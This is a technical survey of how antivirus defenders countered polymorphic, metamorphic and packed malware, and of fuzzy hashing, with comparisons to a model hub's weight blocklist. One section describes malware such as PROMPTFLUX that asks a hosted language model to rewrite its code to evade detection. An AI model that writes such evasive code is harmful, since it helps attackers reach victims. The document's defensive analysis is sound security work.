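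The main difficulty is deciding when to stop emulating a program. Most programs are clean, and a clean program never reveals a virus, however long it is emulated. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would accept a scanner that slow. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could evade detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. He compares the problem to Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another will ever finish.

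Early emulators used certain instruction sequences as cues for whether to keep running a program. "Boosters" were common in decryption routines, so the scanner continued when it found them, while "stoppers" were rare in such routines. Several stoppers before any booster suggested a clean program. Stoppers after many boosters suggested that decryption had finished, so the scanner would search for signatures. According to Nachenberg's patent, *Polymorphic virus detection module* (1998), developers treated interrupts, which are requests to the operating system, as stoppers because decryption routines have no reason to use them. Virus writers then put interrupts in their routines, and the scanners stopped emulating too early. Every new cue could also break the detection of older viruses, so companies had to retest everything after each change.

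The patent replaces cues with a profile of each engine. On the PC processors of the time, the first byte of an instruction usually determined its type, which gave 256 basic types. No engine used all of them. The engine of the virus Everfire used 8 types in its routines, and an engine called DSCE used 190. The scanner stores a 256-bit profile for each engine, with a one for every type that the engine uses, and then proceeds as follows:

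1. Before emulating anything, it rules out viruses that could not have infected the file, for example because the file is smaller than the virus.
2. It fetches the program's first instruction and rules out every engine whose profile lacks that type.
3. It emulates the instruction, marks any memory that the program changed and fetches the next one.
4. It stops when it has ruled out every engine, or after 1.5 million instructions.
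5. It searches the memory pages that the program ran from, and also the changed pages if the program altered at least 32 bytes, since every polymorphic virus then known altered far more.

The stopping rule works for both clean and infected programs. A clean program soon uses an instruction that no remaining engine would produce. An infected program stays within its engine's profile while it decrypts itself, then starts to run the restored body, which can use any instruction, so the last engine drops out just when the virus has become readable. In both cases, the scanner then searches the memory.

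If programs used all 256 instruction types equally often, a single instruction would let the scanner rule out Everfire 97 percent of the time but DSCE only 26 percent of the time. After ten instructions, about 5 percent of clean programs would still look compatible with DSCE. Real programs mostly use common types, which a versatile engine probably uses too, so the scanner would need more instructions than this to rule out DSCE. The limit of 1.5 million instructions keeps the scanner from getting stuck in an endless loop.

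Nachenberg tested the design on six engines and twelve individual viruses. He infected 200 files with each, used 100 to build the profile and scanned the other 100. His scanner found every infection. He also tested four rival products, three of which used emulation with cues, on 17 engines and viruses. Each product caught all the infections for between 5 and 15 of them. One still missed some MtE infections, although that engine was years old by then. Nachenberg was testing his own invention on viruses it had already profiled, so the results don't show how well it would detect new engines. But the rivals differed widely in what they caught, which shows that having an emulator was not enough.

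Nachenberg says emulation let a researcher add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. Once the scanner had an emulator, the researcher needed little more than a signature from the decrypted body. That was about as much work as an ordinary virus required, even if the virus writer had spent weeks or months on the polymorphic engine.

Viruses could still defeat emulation. An emulator imitates a particular processor, and Nachenberg points out that a virus could use instructions that work only on an older one. The scanner could emulate every file about 20 times, once for each processor type and revision, but that would make it too slow to use. Other viruses wasted the emulator's time. A Windows virus called Crypto, for example, did not store its key and had to find it by trial and error. Others ran only under certain conditions, such as on weekdays.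 If the simulated computer's clock was set to Sunday, such a virus did nothing for the emulator to detect.

### Metamorphic viruses

Emulation relies on the whole virus body, or a long enough part of it, being decrypted in memory at some point. Ször and Ferrie use the existence of such a point to decide whether a virus is polymorphic in the traditional sense. There is no such point with a metamorphic virus, because its body differs from copy to copy in memory as well as in the file.

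Signatures could still detect the early examples because, like Bad Boy, they kept recognizable pieces. W95/Regswap, from December 1998, used different registers in each generation but otherwise kept the same code, so signatures with wildcards could find it. W32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which gave 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but each subroutine stayed intact, so a signature for one of them was enough to detect the virus.

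Viruses from 2000 and 2001 left much less for signatures to match. W95/Zperm inserted jumps and useless instructions between its real ones and removed them again in later copies, so no signature worked in the file or in memory. W32/Evol also altered the constant numbers in its code, so signatures based on them failed after the third generation. W95/Zmist took a program apart, moved its code aside, inserted itself in the gaps and rebuilt the program. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their test infections, which not even the virus's author had expected.

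Emulators still helped, but researchers could no longer wait for a known body and compare its bytes. They looked instead for things that the virus had to do in every version. The DOS virus ACG, for example, always called the operating system with the same values in two registers. An analyst could stop the emulator at each such call, check those values and identify ACG after enough matches. W95/Puron always executed the same core instructions in the same order, so a scanner could skip the useless instructions mixed in with them and compare the sequence. Evol assembled its constant data in memory just before using it, so a scanner could pause there and read it.

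Each of these methods required a person to study one virus closely, the work that emulation had saved. Shortcuts caused false positives. For example, encrypted copies of Zmist enlarged one section of the program in memory by at least 32 kilobytes without enlarging it on disk. A scanner could flag any file with this feature, but many harmless compressed programs have it too. Most products also still missed ACG from time to time in Virus Bulletin's regular tests.

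Metamorphic viruses never became common. They were harder to write than polymorphic viruses, and the DOS examples had caused users few problems. Criminals later found it easier to keep the engine on their own servers and send each victim a newly altered file, so antivirus companies had no engine to analyze.

### Malware that asks a language model for new code

A few malware authors have recently tried to have a language model do the rewriting. The clearest example is PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that Google's Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025. It contains an access key for Gemini, Google's model, and a prepared request for code changes that would help it avoid antivirus detection. One version asks Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour. It is designed as a metamorphic virus whose rewriting engine runs on Google's servers.

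PROMPTFLUX seems to have achieved very little. In one sample, the author had switched off the function meant to replace the script with its new version. Google judged that the malware was still in development and could not, in that state, compromise a victim's computer or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources associated with it. Because that sample did not rewrite itself, it gives no evidence of how often rewritten copies would get past a scanner that could detect the original.

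The same Google report described PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian military hacking group APT28 used in real operations against Ukraine. The program sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face, which wrote commands for finding and collecting information on the victim's computer but did not rewrite the malware. In February 2026 Google also described HONESTCUE, which requests the source code of its next stage from Gemini and compiles it in memory, without saving the result to disk. Fixed signatures for that stage are of little use if the model writes it differently each time, but scanners can look for the part that sends the request, which stays the same.

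Malware that uses a language model to rewrite its code is in one way harder for antivirus companies to detect than viruses that used MtE. Nobody can list everything a model might write, so there is no equivalent of Stolz's proof or Nachenberg's profiles. But malware that calls a hosted model needs an internet connection, an address to contact and a working key. Antivirus companies can search for these, and the provider can cancel the key for every copy at once. Malware could avoid this by carrying its own open-weight model, but even a small one takes up hundreds of megabytes, whereas most DOS viruses fitted in four kilobytes.

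### A re-saved model compared with an encrypted virus

A re-saved weight file is most like an encrypted virus, because its bytes change but its function doesn't. Both have to be unpacked before use. The virus decrypts its own body, and the software that runs the model reads the arrays into memory. A hub can therefore do what an emulator does and examine the file after it has been unpacked. If somebody only edited the metadata, reordered the arrays or converted the format at full precision, the numbers in memory are identical to the listed ones, and an exact comparison works again.

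The hub's task is easier than the antivirus company's in one respect. Loading a safetensors file runs no code from the file and has a definite end, so the hub does not have to guess when to stop. Quantization is harder to deal with, because loading a quantized file produces only approximations of the original weights. The hub would need a test for how close they are to the listed ones. A fine-tuned model is even more like a metamorphic virus, because no version of the listed weights exists in the file or in memory.

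A polymorphic virus contains an engine that rewrites its code, whereas a weight file changes only when a person runs a program on it. The maintainers of a blocklist therefore have no hidden engine to take apart, but people mostly use a few public conversion programs, which the maintainers could run on a listed model to see what comes out. This would cover ordinary conversions but not those made with a new program written to get past the list.

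A weight file doesn't replicate either, which weakens the case for demanding perfect detection. Bontchev's standard made sense for viruses because a single missed infection could reinfect a whole computer. If a hub misses one altered copy in ten, those copies don't spread to other files on the hub by themselves, though people may download them and upload them elsewhere. Uploads of the same copy are identical, so one report and one new hash would stop them all, which never worked against a polymorphic virus.

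But a virus could not react when a scanner caught it, and all of MtE's routines came from one fixed program. Someone whose upload a hub refuses can alter the model and try again, using a different method each time.

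## Packers and the mass production of unique files

A malware author can use a packer, instead of writing a mutation engine, to make a file that scanners have never seen. Packers compress or encrypt a program, changing nearly all of its bytes. They work on almost any program, and some are free. Packing became far more common than metamorphic code. *WaveAtlas* (2016), a study of malware packers, reports that Daniel Reynaud analyzed 100,000 malware samples in 2010 and found that more than 95 percent were packed. His samples came from a honeypot, a decoy computer that collects attacks, and 56 percent belonged to one malware family, so the figure may not hold for malware in general. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found a packing rate of at least 75 percent in files that a security company had gathered from customers over about three years.

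### From program to packed file and back

A Windows program file starts with a header, which gives the position of each part of the file and the first instruction to run. The machine code, the program's data and resources such as icons follow. Packing and unpacking then work like this:

1. The packer compresses or encrypts the code and data into a single block.
2. It writes a new file that contains a new header, the block and a short unpacking routine, and makes the routine the first thing to run.
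3. When the user launches the new file, the routine restores the original code and data in memory.
4. The routine jumps to the first instruction of the original program, which then runs normally.

A packer hides a program's code much as an encrypted virus such as Cascade hid its own body. But a packer is a separate tool, so the malware author doesn't need to understand how it works.

The packed file shares almost no bytes with the original. Compression replaces repeated material with short references to its earlier occurrence, and encryption scrambles every byte with a key. If the packed block is 400,000 bytes long and looks random, the chance that a particular 16-byte signature from the original program appears anywhere in it is about one in 10^33. Two copies of the program encrypted with different keys will agree at about one position in 256, as any two random files would. The icon, a few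 header entries and the unpacking routine may survive, but the routine usually identifies the packer and not the program inside.

A compressor that uses no key normally produces the same file every time it packs the same program. This gives the malware one new hash, which a defender can list like any other. To produce a different file each time, the packer has to vary something, such as an encryption key.

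### Packers that never show the whole program

A scanner can still find a packed program's original code in memory if all of it is there at once. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, in *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* (2015), tested how often this is true. They ran packed programs in an emulator, recorded every write to memory and noted when a program ran code it had written earlier. They sorted packers into six types by how hard it is to recover the original code.

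One set of samples contained 685 programs packed with 389 known packers, many of them commercial. The other came from malware submitted to a public analysis service between 2007 and 2014. To find custom packers, the researchers chose files that contained nearly random data but matched no known packer.

| Type | How the program returns to memory | Known packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
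| I | One routine restores everything, then starts the program | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several routines run in sequence, each unpacking the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines that also jump back to earlier ones | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Packer code keeps running alongside the program, but the whole program is in memory at some moment | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | The packer restores each piece when the program needs it | 0.9% | 0.8% |
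| VI | The packer restores each piece just before it runs and hides it again afterwards | 1.8% | 0.2% |

UPX, a free compressor, is the standard example of Type I. Armadillo, a commercial product for protecting legitimate software, can work as Type VI. It runs the program in one process and monitors it from another. When the program reaches a part that is still hidden, the second process fills it in, one 4-kilobyte page of memory at a time. A scanner that copies the memory at any moment gets only a fragment of the program.

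The first four types, in which the whole program is in memory at some moment, made up about 97 percent of the samples with known packers and 99 percent of those with custom ones. These shares are probably a little too high. The researchers counted a sample as Type III when they could not separate the packer's code from the program's. They also left out packers that translate a program into a private instruction set and interpret it, because these never restore the original code to memory. They took at most one sample per malware family per month, so the table reflects the variety of custom packers rather than the number of infections each type caused.

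Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found no trend towards more complex packers between 2007 and 2014, although the advanced tools were easy to get. Types V and VI take more work to build and slow the program down. Another possible explanation, they suggest, is that an average Type III packer may already be enough to get past automated scanners.

### Unpacking by recipe or by running the file

An antivirus company can write a dedicated unpacker for each packer. An analyst works out what the unpacking routine does and writes a program that does the same without running the suspect file. The unpacker is fast and recovers the exact original, but it works only for packers that someone has studied, and often only for one version. This approach is reasonable for UPX but much less practical for custom packers, which protected 35 percent of packed malware according to earlier research that Ugarte-Pedrero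 and colleagues cite.

The more general method is to let the file unpack itself, either in an emulator of the kind that defeated polymorphic viruses or on a monitored machine. The scanner looks for memory that the program writes and then runs, a sign of unpacking, and searches that memory for ordinary signatures. Nearly all antivirus products did some form of this by 2015.

An unpacker has to search the right code at the right time. In about 10 percent of the samples with known packers and 14 percent of those with custom ones, the original program was not in the last layer of code to appear, although many unpackers were designed to look for it there. One sample protected by a packer called ACProtect had up to 216 layers, with the original program in the second. The rest held the packer's own code, so an unpacker that waited for the last layer would have missed the program. Searching each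 new layer as it appears avoids this mistake but takes longer, and it still recovers only fragments with Type VI packers.

A model hub can avoid much of this. Windows has to run programs from anyone, but a hub can decide which file formats it accepts and refuse weight files that its own software can't load. Antivirus software, however, can recover the exact bytes that a signature describes by unpacking a program. Packing, unlike quantization, is lossless, because a program restored with even slight changes might crash.

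### Packing as a warning sign

Antivirus companies' third option was to treat packing itself as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) notes that people first compressed programs to save disk space and later to shorten downloads over modems. In 2005 Peter Morley of McAfee argued that a sample must be very suspicious if it used a packer known from malware, or several layers of packers. According to the article, such samples had seemed unlikely in 2005, but times had changed by 2007.

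A rule that flags every packed file would also flag much legitimate software, because software companies pack programs to make copying harder or to protect their code from competitors. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci studied 3 million software downloads in *Exploring the Long Tail*. As Aghakhani and colleagues report the results, 58 percent of the malicious files and 54 percent of the harmless ones used known packers. More than half of the 69 packers appeared in both groups. Some appeared only in malware, so a rule against those packers would have caused fewer false alarms.

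It can be hard to tell whether a file is packed. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues ran 7,729 suspected custom-packed samples, all of which contained nearly random data, but observed no unpacking in 1,641 of them. Those samples may have contained ordinary compressed data, or stopped early because they detected the emulator.

Aghakhani and colleagues studied what a machine-learning classifier learns from packed files without running them. They collected 50,724 Windows programs, keeping only those whose sources agreed on whether they were malicious. Of these, 33,681 were packed malware, 12,647 were packed harmless programs and 4,396 were unpacked harmless programs. They then repacked the collection with nine widely used packers and one of their own, producing 341,444 more files. From each file they extracted 56,543 features, such as header fields, strings, short byte sequences and the names of system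 functions the program imports. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

They first trained it on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, as a careless developer might. It flagged 2.6 percent of new unpacked harmless programs but 23.4 percent of packed harmless ones. In another test, they packed the harmless training files with four of the packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then reversed this for the test files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 12.6 percent, depending on how they divided the packers, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. The classifier had learned to recognize packers and had learned almost nothing about the programs inside them.

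Training the classifier on both malicious and harmless files from the same packers helped. It then did fairly well, because packers leave some traces of the original program. UPX, for instance, keeps one requested system function from each library the program uses. When trained on files from all nine packers and no unpacked files, the classifier wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of harmless programs and missed 11.2 percent of malware.

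These results didn't carry over reliably to packers missing from the training set. When the researchers left out one packer at a time, the classifier flagged fewer than 18 percent of harmless files for six of the nine packers, but 44, 47 and 83 percent for the other three. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42 percent of the packed malware in the original collection, much of which used other packers. The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire program, leaving the classifier little to use besides file size and randomness. Once they removed those two features and rebalanced the data, it did no better than random guessing.

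In February 2019, researchers tested commercial products through VirusTotal, a site that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files and examined the results from six engines that rely on machine learning and do not run the file. These engines flagged between 67 and 92 percent of the harmless files. For every packer, even UPX, each engine's rates of flagging harmless and malicious files differed by less than two percentage points, so in this test its verdict was almost useless for telling whether a packed file was malicious.

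The researchers also used the commercial packer Themida to pack 613 programs that come with Windows 10, and more than ten engines on VirusTotal flagged 564 of them. An installed antivirus product might have avoided some of these errors by checking digital signatures or watching the program run. But many researchers use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data, so new classifiers can learn the same mistakes about packed software.

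Antivirus users are also more likely to switch products after a false alarm. Stewart (2017), in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*, compared home users of Microsoft's antivirus from January to April 2017. Of those who had neither a false alarm nor a miss, 2.1 percent switched to another product, compared with 2.3 percent after a miss and 3.4 percent after a false alarm. People who get false alarms may differ from other users in ways that also make them switch, such as installing more unusual software.

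A model hub would make the equivalent mistake if it treated quantized or converted files as suspicious because one of them could be a listed model, when most are harmless.

### A new file for every victim

A polymorphic virus carried its mutation engine with it. In server-side polymorphism, the engine stays on the distributor's server, out of analysts' reach. Each time a victim follows a link, the server packs the same malicious program with a new key and adds the routine that unpacks it, so each victim gets a different file.

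Without the engine, an antivirus company can't generate a million test samples overnight, as Skulason did with MtE, or work out every form the engine could produce, as Stolz proposed. It can only collect the files that the server sends out, and the operator can block internet addresses that belong to antivirus companies. The operator can also replace the packer as soon as scanners recognize it, and can check new files against antivirus products before sending them out.

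Malware can also change its files on a schedule. In October 2018, Microsoft noticed a surge in Dexphot, malware that tried to install files that changed every 20 to 30 minutes on thousands of devices (Microsoft, 2019). A hash added to a blocklist an hour after the first report would have been at least one version out of date.

Server-side polymorphism changes the package but usually not the program inside. A signature for the unpacked program can therefore detect thousands of different files, if the scanner can unpack them.

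This trick doesn't transfer easily to a model hub. A malware distributor controls the server and can send each visitor a different file, whereas everyone who downloads a model from Hugging Face gets the same files. The uploader can post altered versions, but each one needs its own page, which people have to find. Someone who runs a separate website could alter the weights for each download, but would have to process and send many gigabytes each time. A hub's blocklist would have no effect on that website anyway.

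### How many files appear only once

*Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) used data from Symantec customers who had agreed to report the programs on their machines. Among known malware files, 75 percent appeared on only one machine in 2012 and 86 percent in 2015. In *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017), Microsoft reported that about 96 percent of the malware files its antivirus detected and blocked appeared on only one machine.

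The rise from 86 to 96 percent may not be a trend, since the two companies have different customers and count differently. Each company also sees only its own customers' computers, so a file that Microsoft saw once may also have reached computers that run another product. Some unique files are created on victims' computers rather than on a distributor's server. Neshuta, a virus in the Symantec data, infects every program file it finds on a computer, and each infected program becomes a new file.

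A company can't simply block files that nobody has seen before. Among files that appeared on only one machine, Li and colleagues found 80 harmless ones for every malicious one. The largest source of the harmless files was Microsoft's .NET software, which compiles programs separately on each computer to suit its processor. Other programs write a license key or serial number into their own files. Unique fine-tuned models are likewise normal on a model hub, so a weight file's being new is very weak evidence that it is hazardous.

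The number of unique malicious programs grew from fewer than one million in 2008 to over one billion in 2014, according to antivirus companies' figures cited in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018). Daily counts vary with what each source includes, and the most recent is a second-hand figure from *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2025).

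| Published | Files a day | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nearly 1 million | Malicious files detected | Li and colleagues, citing another report |
| 2018 | Over 2 million | Unique files submitted to VirusTotal, including harmless ones | Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, citing VirusTotal |
| 2020 | Over 680,000 | New files that VirusTotal analyzed, including harmless ones | Aghakhani and colleagues, citing VirusTotal |
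| 2025 | About 350,000 | New malicious and potentially unwanted programs | Thein and colleagues, citing security vendors |

The apparent decline does not show that malware authors are producing less. Thein and colleagues give the daily figure alongside a total of 897 million malware instances for 2020, which would be about 2.5 million a day, seven times the daily figure. One of the two numbers may be a running total, and the daily figure could be several years old. All the counts also measure files, so one program that a server packs a million times can add a million to the total.

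### What a hash list can still do

If packing a program takes one second of computing time, one ordinary machine can produce 86,400 unique files a day. To list one of them, a defender has to obtain it, decide that it is malicious and distribute the hash, and this helps only if somebody else meets the same file later. About 96 percent of the malicious files that Microsoft's customers met never reached a second customer. When new files take almost no effort to make, a list of file hashes covers only files that have already been found. Defenders had to look for something harder to change, such as the program inside the package or what it does. A weights file can be made unique just as easily by editing its metadata, while changing the weights themselves takes more effort.

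Antivirus companies nevertheless kept using hashes, because some malware still spreads as identical copies. Microsoft's figures look different if one counts customers' encounters with malware instead of files. According to Stewart's slides, threats seen once made up 55 percent of encounters in 2017, and threats seen more than a thousand times made up 26 percent. If each threat in that chart is one file, a list updated immediately after every first sighting could have stopped between 41 and 44 percent of encounters. A real list would have stopped fewer because updates take time. Li and colleagues found something similar among 800 malware families. About 31 percent used only files that each appeared on a single machine, but 60 percent used only files that appeared on several.

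Checking a hash also takes less computation than any other test a scanner can run. If the hash matches, the scanner can block the file without emulating it, which leaves more time for unknown files.

Hashes also give analysts a common name for a file that antivirus companies may name differently. Thein and colleagues checked the SHA-256 hash of each of their samples against VirusTotal and two malware collections, MalwareBazaar and VX Underground. A company that has been attacked can publish the hashes of the files it found so that others can search for them.

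Searching by hash is useful after a break-in because copies already made stay the same. If investigators find a malicious program on one computer, they can look for its hash on all the others and in backups. In *Finding Contextual Clues to Malware Using a Large Corpus*, Rowe found 398,949 hash values of malware among 248 million files from 3,961 drives. He used them to look for other clues in the drives' file records that might tell an investigator which files to check first. But a hash search will miss a second copy that the attacker packed differently, so finding no match doesn't prove that a computer is clean.

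Antivirus companies also use hashes to keep track of files they haven't yet judged. *Guilt by Association* describes a Symantec system that used hashes to identify 10.1 billion files on 119 million machines. The system judged an unknown file partly by whether known malicious or harmless files tended to appear on the same machines. Li and colleagues point out that this works poorly for a file that exists on only one machine.

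## Fuzzy hashing with ssdeep, sdhash and TLSH

A fuzzy hash gives similar files similar strings, so a defender with one sample of a malicious program can look for near matches as well as identical copies.

The method comes from spam filtering. In 2002 Andrew Tridgell wrote spamsum, a program to recognize emails that were similar but not identical to known spam. Kornblum (2006), in *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing*, adapted it for forensic investigators and released it as ssdeep. Kornblum wanted to recognize known files even after somebody had inserted, changed or deleted data. VirusTotal and other malware collections now publish ssdeep hashes for their samples, and the US government's reference library of software offers about 21 million ssdeep hashes.

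### How ssdeep cuts and compares files

An obvious way to recognize a partly changed file is to cut it into pieces of equal size and hash each piece. Forensic tools did this before ssdeep, so that a copying error would spoil only one hash. But if somebody inserts a byte near the beginning, every later byte moves along by one place, and all the later pieces change. ssdeep avoids this by choosing the cuts from the file's content:

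1. It slides a window of seven bytes through the file and computes a number from the bytes inside it. This is a rolling hash, which the program can update cheaply at each step by removing the influence of the oldest byte and adding that of the newest.
2. It divides the number by a block size b and ends a piece wherever the remainder is b − 1. This happens about once every b bytes.
3. It computes an ordinary hash of each piece, keeps only six bits of it and writes them as one of 64 characters.
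4. It joins the characters into a digest.

ssdeep chooses a block size of 3, 6, 12 or a further doubling to give between 32 and 64 characters. For a 300,000-byte file, the block size would normally be 6,144, which gives about 49 characters.

A toy version shows why this works. Suppose a file consists of the digits 417225736175827. We cut it after every 7 and reduce each piece to the last digit of the sum of its digits. The second piece, 2257, adds up to 16 and becomes 6. The table compares this rule with cutting after every four digits when someone inserts a 9 into that piece.

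| Rule | File | Pieces | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut after every 7 | Original | 417, 2257, 3617, 5827 | 2672 |
| Cut after every 7 | With the 9 | 417, 22957, 3617, 5827 | 2572 |
| Cut after four digits | Original | 4172, 2573, 6175, 827 | 4797 |
| Cut after four digits | With the 9 | 4172, 2957, 3617, 5827 | 4372 |

When the cuts depend on the content, the insertion changes one character, but with equal pieces it changes every character after that point. Inserting a 7 instead would have created an extra cut and turned the 6 into two characters.

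ssdeep compares two digests by computing an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and changes of characters that turn one string into the other. In Kornblum's paper an insertion or deletion has a weight of 1, a change 3 and a swap of two characters 5. Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert (2022), in *ssdeeper*, found that the actual program uses 2 for a change and in effect 4 for a swap. If e is the edit distance and the digests have lengths l₁ and l₂, the score is 100 − 100e/(l₁ + l₂). The toy digests 2672 and 2572 differ in one character, so they would score 100 − 200/8 = 75. Two 64-character digests that differ in one character would score about 98.

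Kornblum tried the program on a Word document containing the Gettysburg Address. He changed the font, inserted two paragraphs, reversed several clauses and added "I AM THE LIZARD KING!" a few dozen times at the end. The edited document still scored 57 against the original. He also cut a picture file of 313,478 bytes into fragments. The first 120,000 bytes scored 54 and the last 113,478 scored 65, although the last fragment would not have opened as a picture.

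The short digest causes several problems. Only digests with the same block size are comparable, so the program stores a second digest at twice the block size. Even then, two files usually can't be compared if one is more than about four times as long as the other. A changed piece also has a 1 in 64 chance of getting the same character as before. Jakobs and colleagues cut 4,458 real files into 66,870 fragments and found that ssdeep often gave even small fragments a score of 100. A score of 100 therefore doesn't mean two files are identical, and Kornblum recommended computing an ordinary hash first.

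### TLSH and sdhash

Oliver, Cheng and Chen, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, designed the fuzzy hash presented in *TLSH* (2013). It counts short combinations of bytes across the whole file, without cutting the file into pieces, and records which combinations are common. *Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025) describes TLSH as a standard for malware analysis.

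TLSH slides a five-byte window through the file. From the bytes A, B, C, D and E it takes the triplets ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE and ADE. It leaves out the other four because later positions of the window would count them again. A small hash function assigns each triplet to one of 128 buckets, and TLSH adds one to that bucket's count. At the end, it sorts the buckets into quarters by count and gives each bucket two bits, from 00 for the lowest quarter to 11 for the highest.

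With eight buckets instead of 128, the counts might be 12, 3, 9, 20, 5, 14, 7 and 1. From lowest to highest, the quarters are 1 and 3, 5 and 7, 9 and 12, and 14 and 20. Numbering the quarters from 0 to 3 and replacing each count with its quarter's number gives the digest 2 0 2 3 1 3 1 0. If an edit changes the counts to 11, 4, 10, 19, 8, 13, 6 and 2, each bucket stays in its quarter and the digest stays the same.

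In a real file, a small edit has a tiny effect. A one-megabyte file produces about six million triplets, or about 47,000 per bucket. Inserting one byte adds 30 triplets and removes 24, so a bucket will change quarters only if its count was already close to the boundary.

The full digest has 32 bytes for the buckets and a three-byte header with a checksum, the logarithm of the file's length and two ratios between the quarter boundaries. TLSH gives a distance rather than a similarity score, so 0 means the files are identical or nearly identical, and the distance can exceed 100. For each bucket, TLSH adds the difference between the two files' quarters, except that a bucket in the lowest quarter of one file and the highest of the other adds 6 instead of 3. Differences in the header also add to the distance.

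Under this rule, if the buckets of two unrelated files fell into quarters at random, each bucket would add 1.625 to the distance on average, and all 128 would add 208. A distance well below 200 is therefore evidence of some similarity, though real files of the same type are often closer to each other than random data would be.

sdhash, by the forensics researcher Vassil Roussev, looks for unusual passages. It selects sequences of 64 bytes that are statistically improbable, hashes them and marks the results in a table of bits. Two files get a high score, up to 100, if their tables have many marked bits in common. According to *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* (2017), sdhash is slower than ssdeep but matches files much better, because ssdeep handles reordered bytes badly. Moving the second half of a file in front of the first would put ssdeep's characters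 in the wrong order, but nearly all the 64-byte sequences would survive.

*Beyond Precision and Recall* (Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti, 2018) compares the three methods by analogy with text. To match two documents, ssdeep would need them to share something like a chapter, and sdhash something like a phrase. TLSH would also match documents that merely use similar words, such as two texts in the same language.

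### Small changes to programs

Security companies adopted ssdeep partly because of a test that the volunteer group ShadowServer published in 2007, which covered only two malware families. Later studies contradicted one another. In 2012 French and Casey tested 1,500 samples from 13 families and found that ssdeep grouped some families perfectly and failed almost completely on others. A 2014 study found TLSH useful for grouping malware, but Upchurch and Zhou, who checked their data by hand in 2015, placed it far behind ssdeep and sdhash.

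Pagani and colleagues tried to explain such contradictions by examining a few programs closely instead of running another large experiment. They tested whether fuzzy hashes could recognize a library inside a program, the same program recompiled with other settings or another compiler, and programs that share most of their source code. They concluded that ssdeep's approach is poorly suited to programs in general, and that either TLSH or sdhash works better, depending on the task.

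They also found that a single changed instruction could reduce a similarity score to zero if it was in the wrong place. In one case, adding two instructions that do nothing was enough. These instructions pushed some functions further down the file, so the references to those functions had to change. The code section then grew past a size limit, which moved the sections behind it, and references to their contents changed as well. Eight sections of the program ended up different. The compiler had spread the effects of the edit across the file, so ssdeep found few long unchanged pieces.

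In another test, the researchers made one small change at a time to the source code of an SSH client, a program for logging in to remote computers, and recompiled it after each change. The table shows the range of scores, all on a scale where 100 is most similar.

| Change to the source code | ssdeep | sdhash | TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different comparison operator | 0–100 | 22–100 | 99–100 |
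| A new condition | 0–100 | 37–100 | 96–99 |
| A different constant | 0–97 | 35–100 | 97–99 |

A score could easily drop from 97 to 0, depending on which line changed. TLSH scores varied far less because moving code around hardly affects how often each combination of bytes occurs. But a method that tolerates more changes may also match more unrelated programs, so TLSH isn't necessarily the best choice for a blocklist.

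*Family Ties*, a 2025 study by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, tested how well fuzzy hashes group malware into families, using 79,993 Windows samples from 1,177 families. ssdeep and TLSH were among the features with a precision of 94 to 97 percent, so they rarely put different families in one group. The study focused on these errors rather than on how many samples from the same family the hashes failed to group together.

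Thein and colleagues compared ssdeep and TLSH on Windows malware from January to March 2024 using K-means, which divides data points into a chosen number of groups. TLSH separated families more clearly, while ssdeep blended most of them together, apart from a few such as WannaCry. The researchers judged this mainly from plots and published no accuracy figures. They also converted each digest into a list of numbers and measured straight-line distances between the lists, instead of using the programs' own comparison rules. This probably put ssdeep at a disadvantage, because inserting one character into an ssdeep digest shifts every character after it.

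### Choosing a threshold

Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a score, and someone has to choose which scores count as a match. Oliver and colleagues tested possible cutoffs on 55,822 pairs of files known to be different and 8,766 pairs known to be similar. The different files included malware from 109 families, web pages and texts. The similar files were samples from three malware families, and 79 texts with 14 altered versions of each.

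Tan (2021), in *BCD*, ran a harder test on samples of Mirai, malware that infects routers and cameras. Tan took versions built for nine processor architectures, translated their functions into a common intermediate language and compared 893,116 pairs. In 3,473 pairs, both functions had the same name, which Tan counted as a correct match.

The table shows the results for TLSH at various thresholds. A pair counts as a match if its distance is below the threshold.

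| Threshold | Similar pairs found (Oliver and colleagues) | False matches (Oliver and colleagues) | Same-named functions found (Tan) | False matches (Tan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32.2% | 0.002% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 0.5% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| 70 | 83.6% | 1.8% | 42.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 10.1% |
| 150 | 98.1% | 24.3% | 80.4% | 34.7% |
| 200 | 98.8% | 50.1% | 94.4% | 67.1% |

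In both tests, a stricter threshold missed most of the variants, and a looser one matched many unrelated items. But at a threshold of 100, TLSH found nearly all the similar pairs in the first test and little more than half in the second. A company therefore can't take a threshold from a published test and expect the same error rates on its own files.

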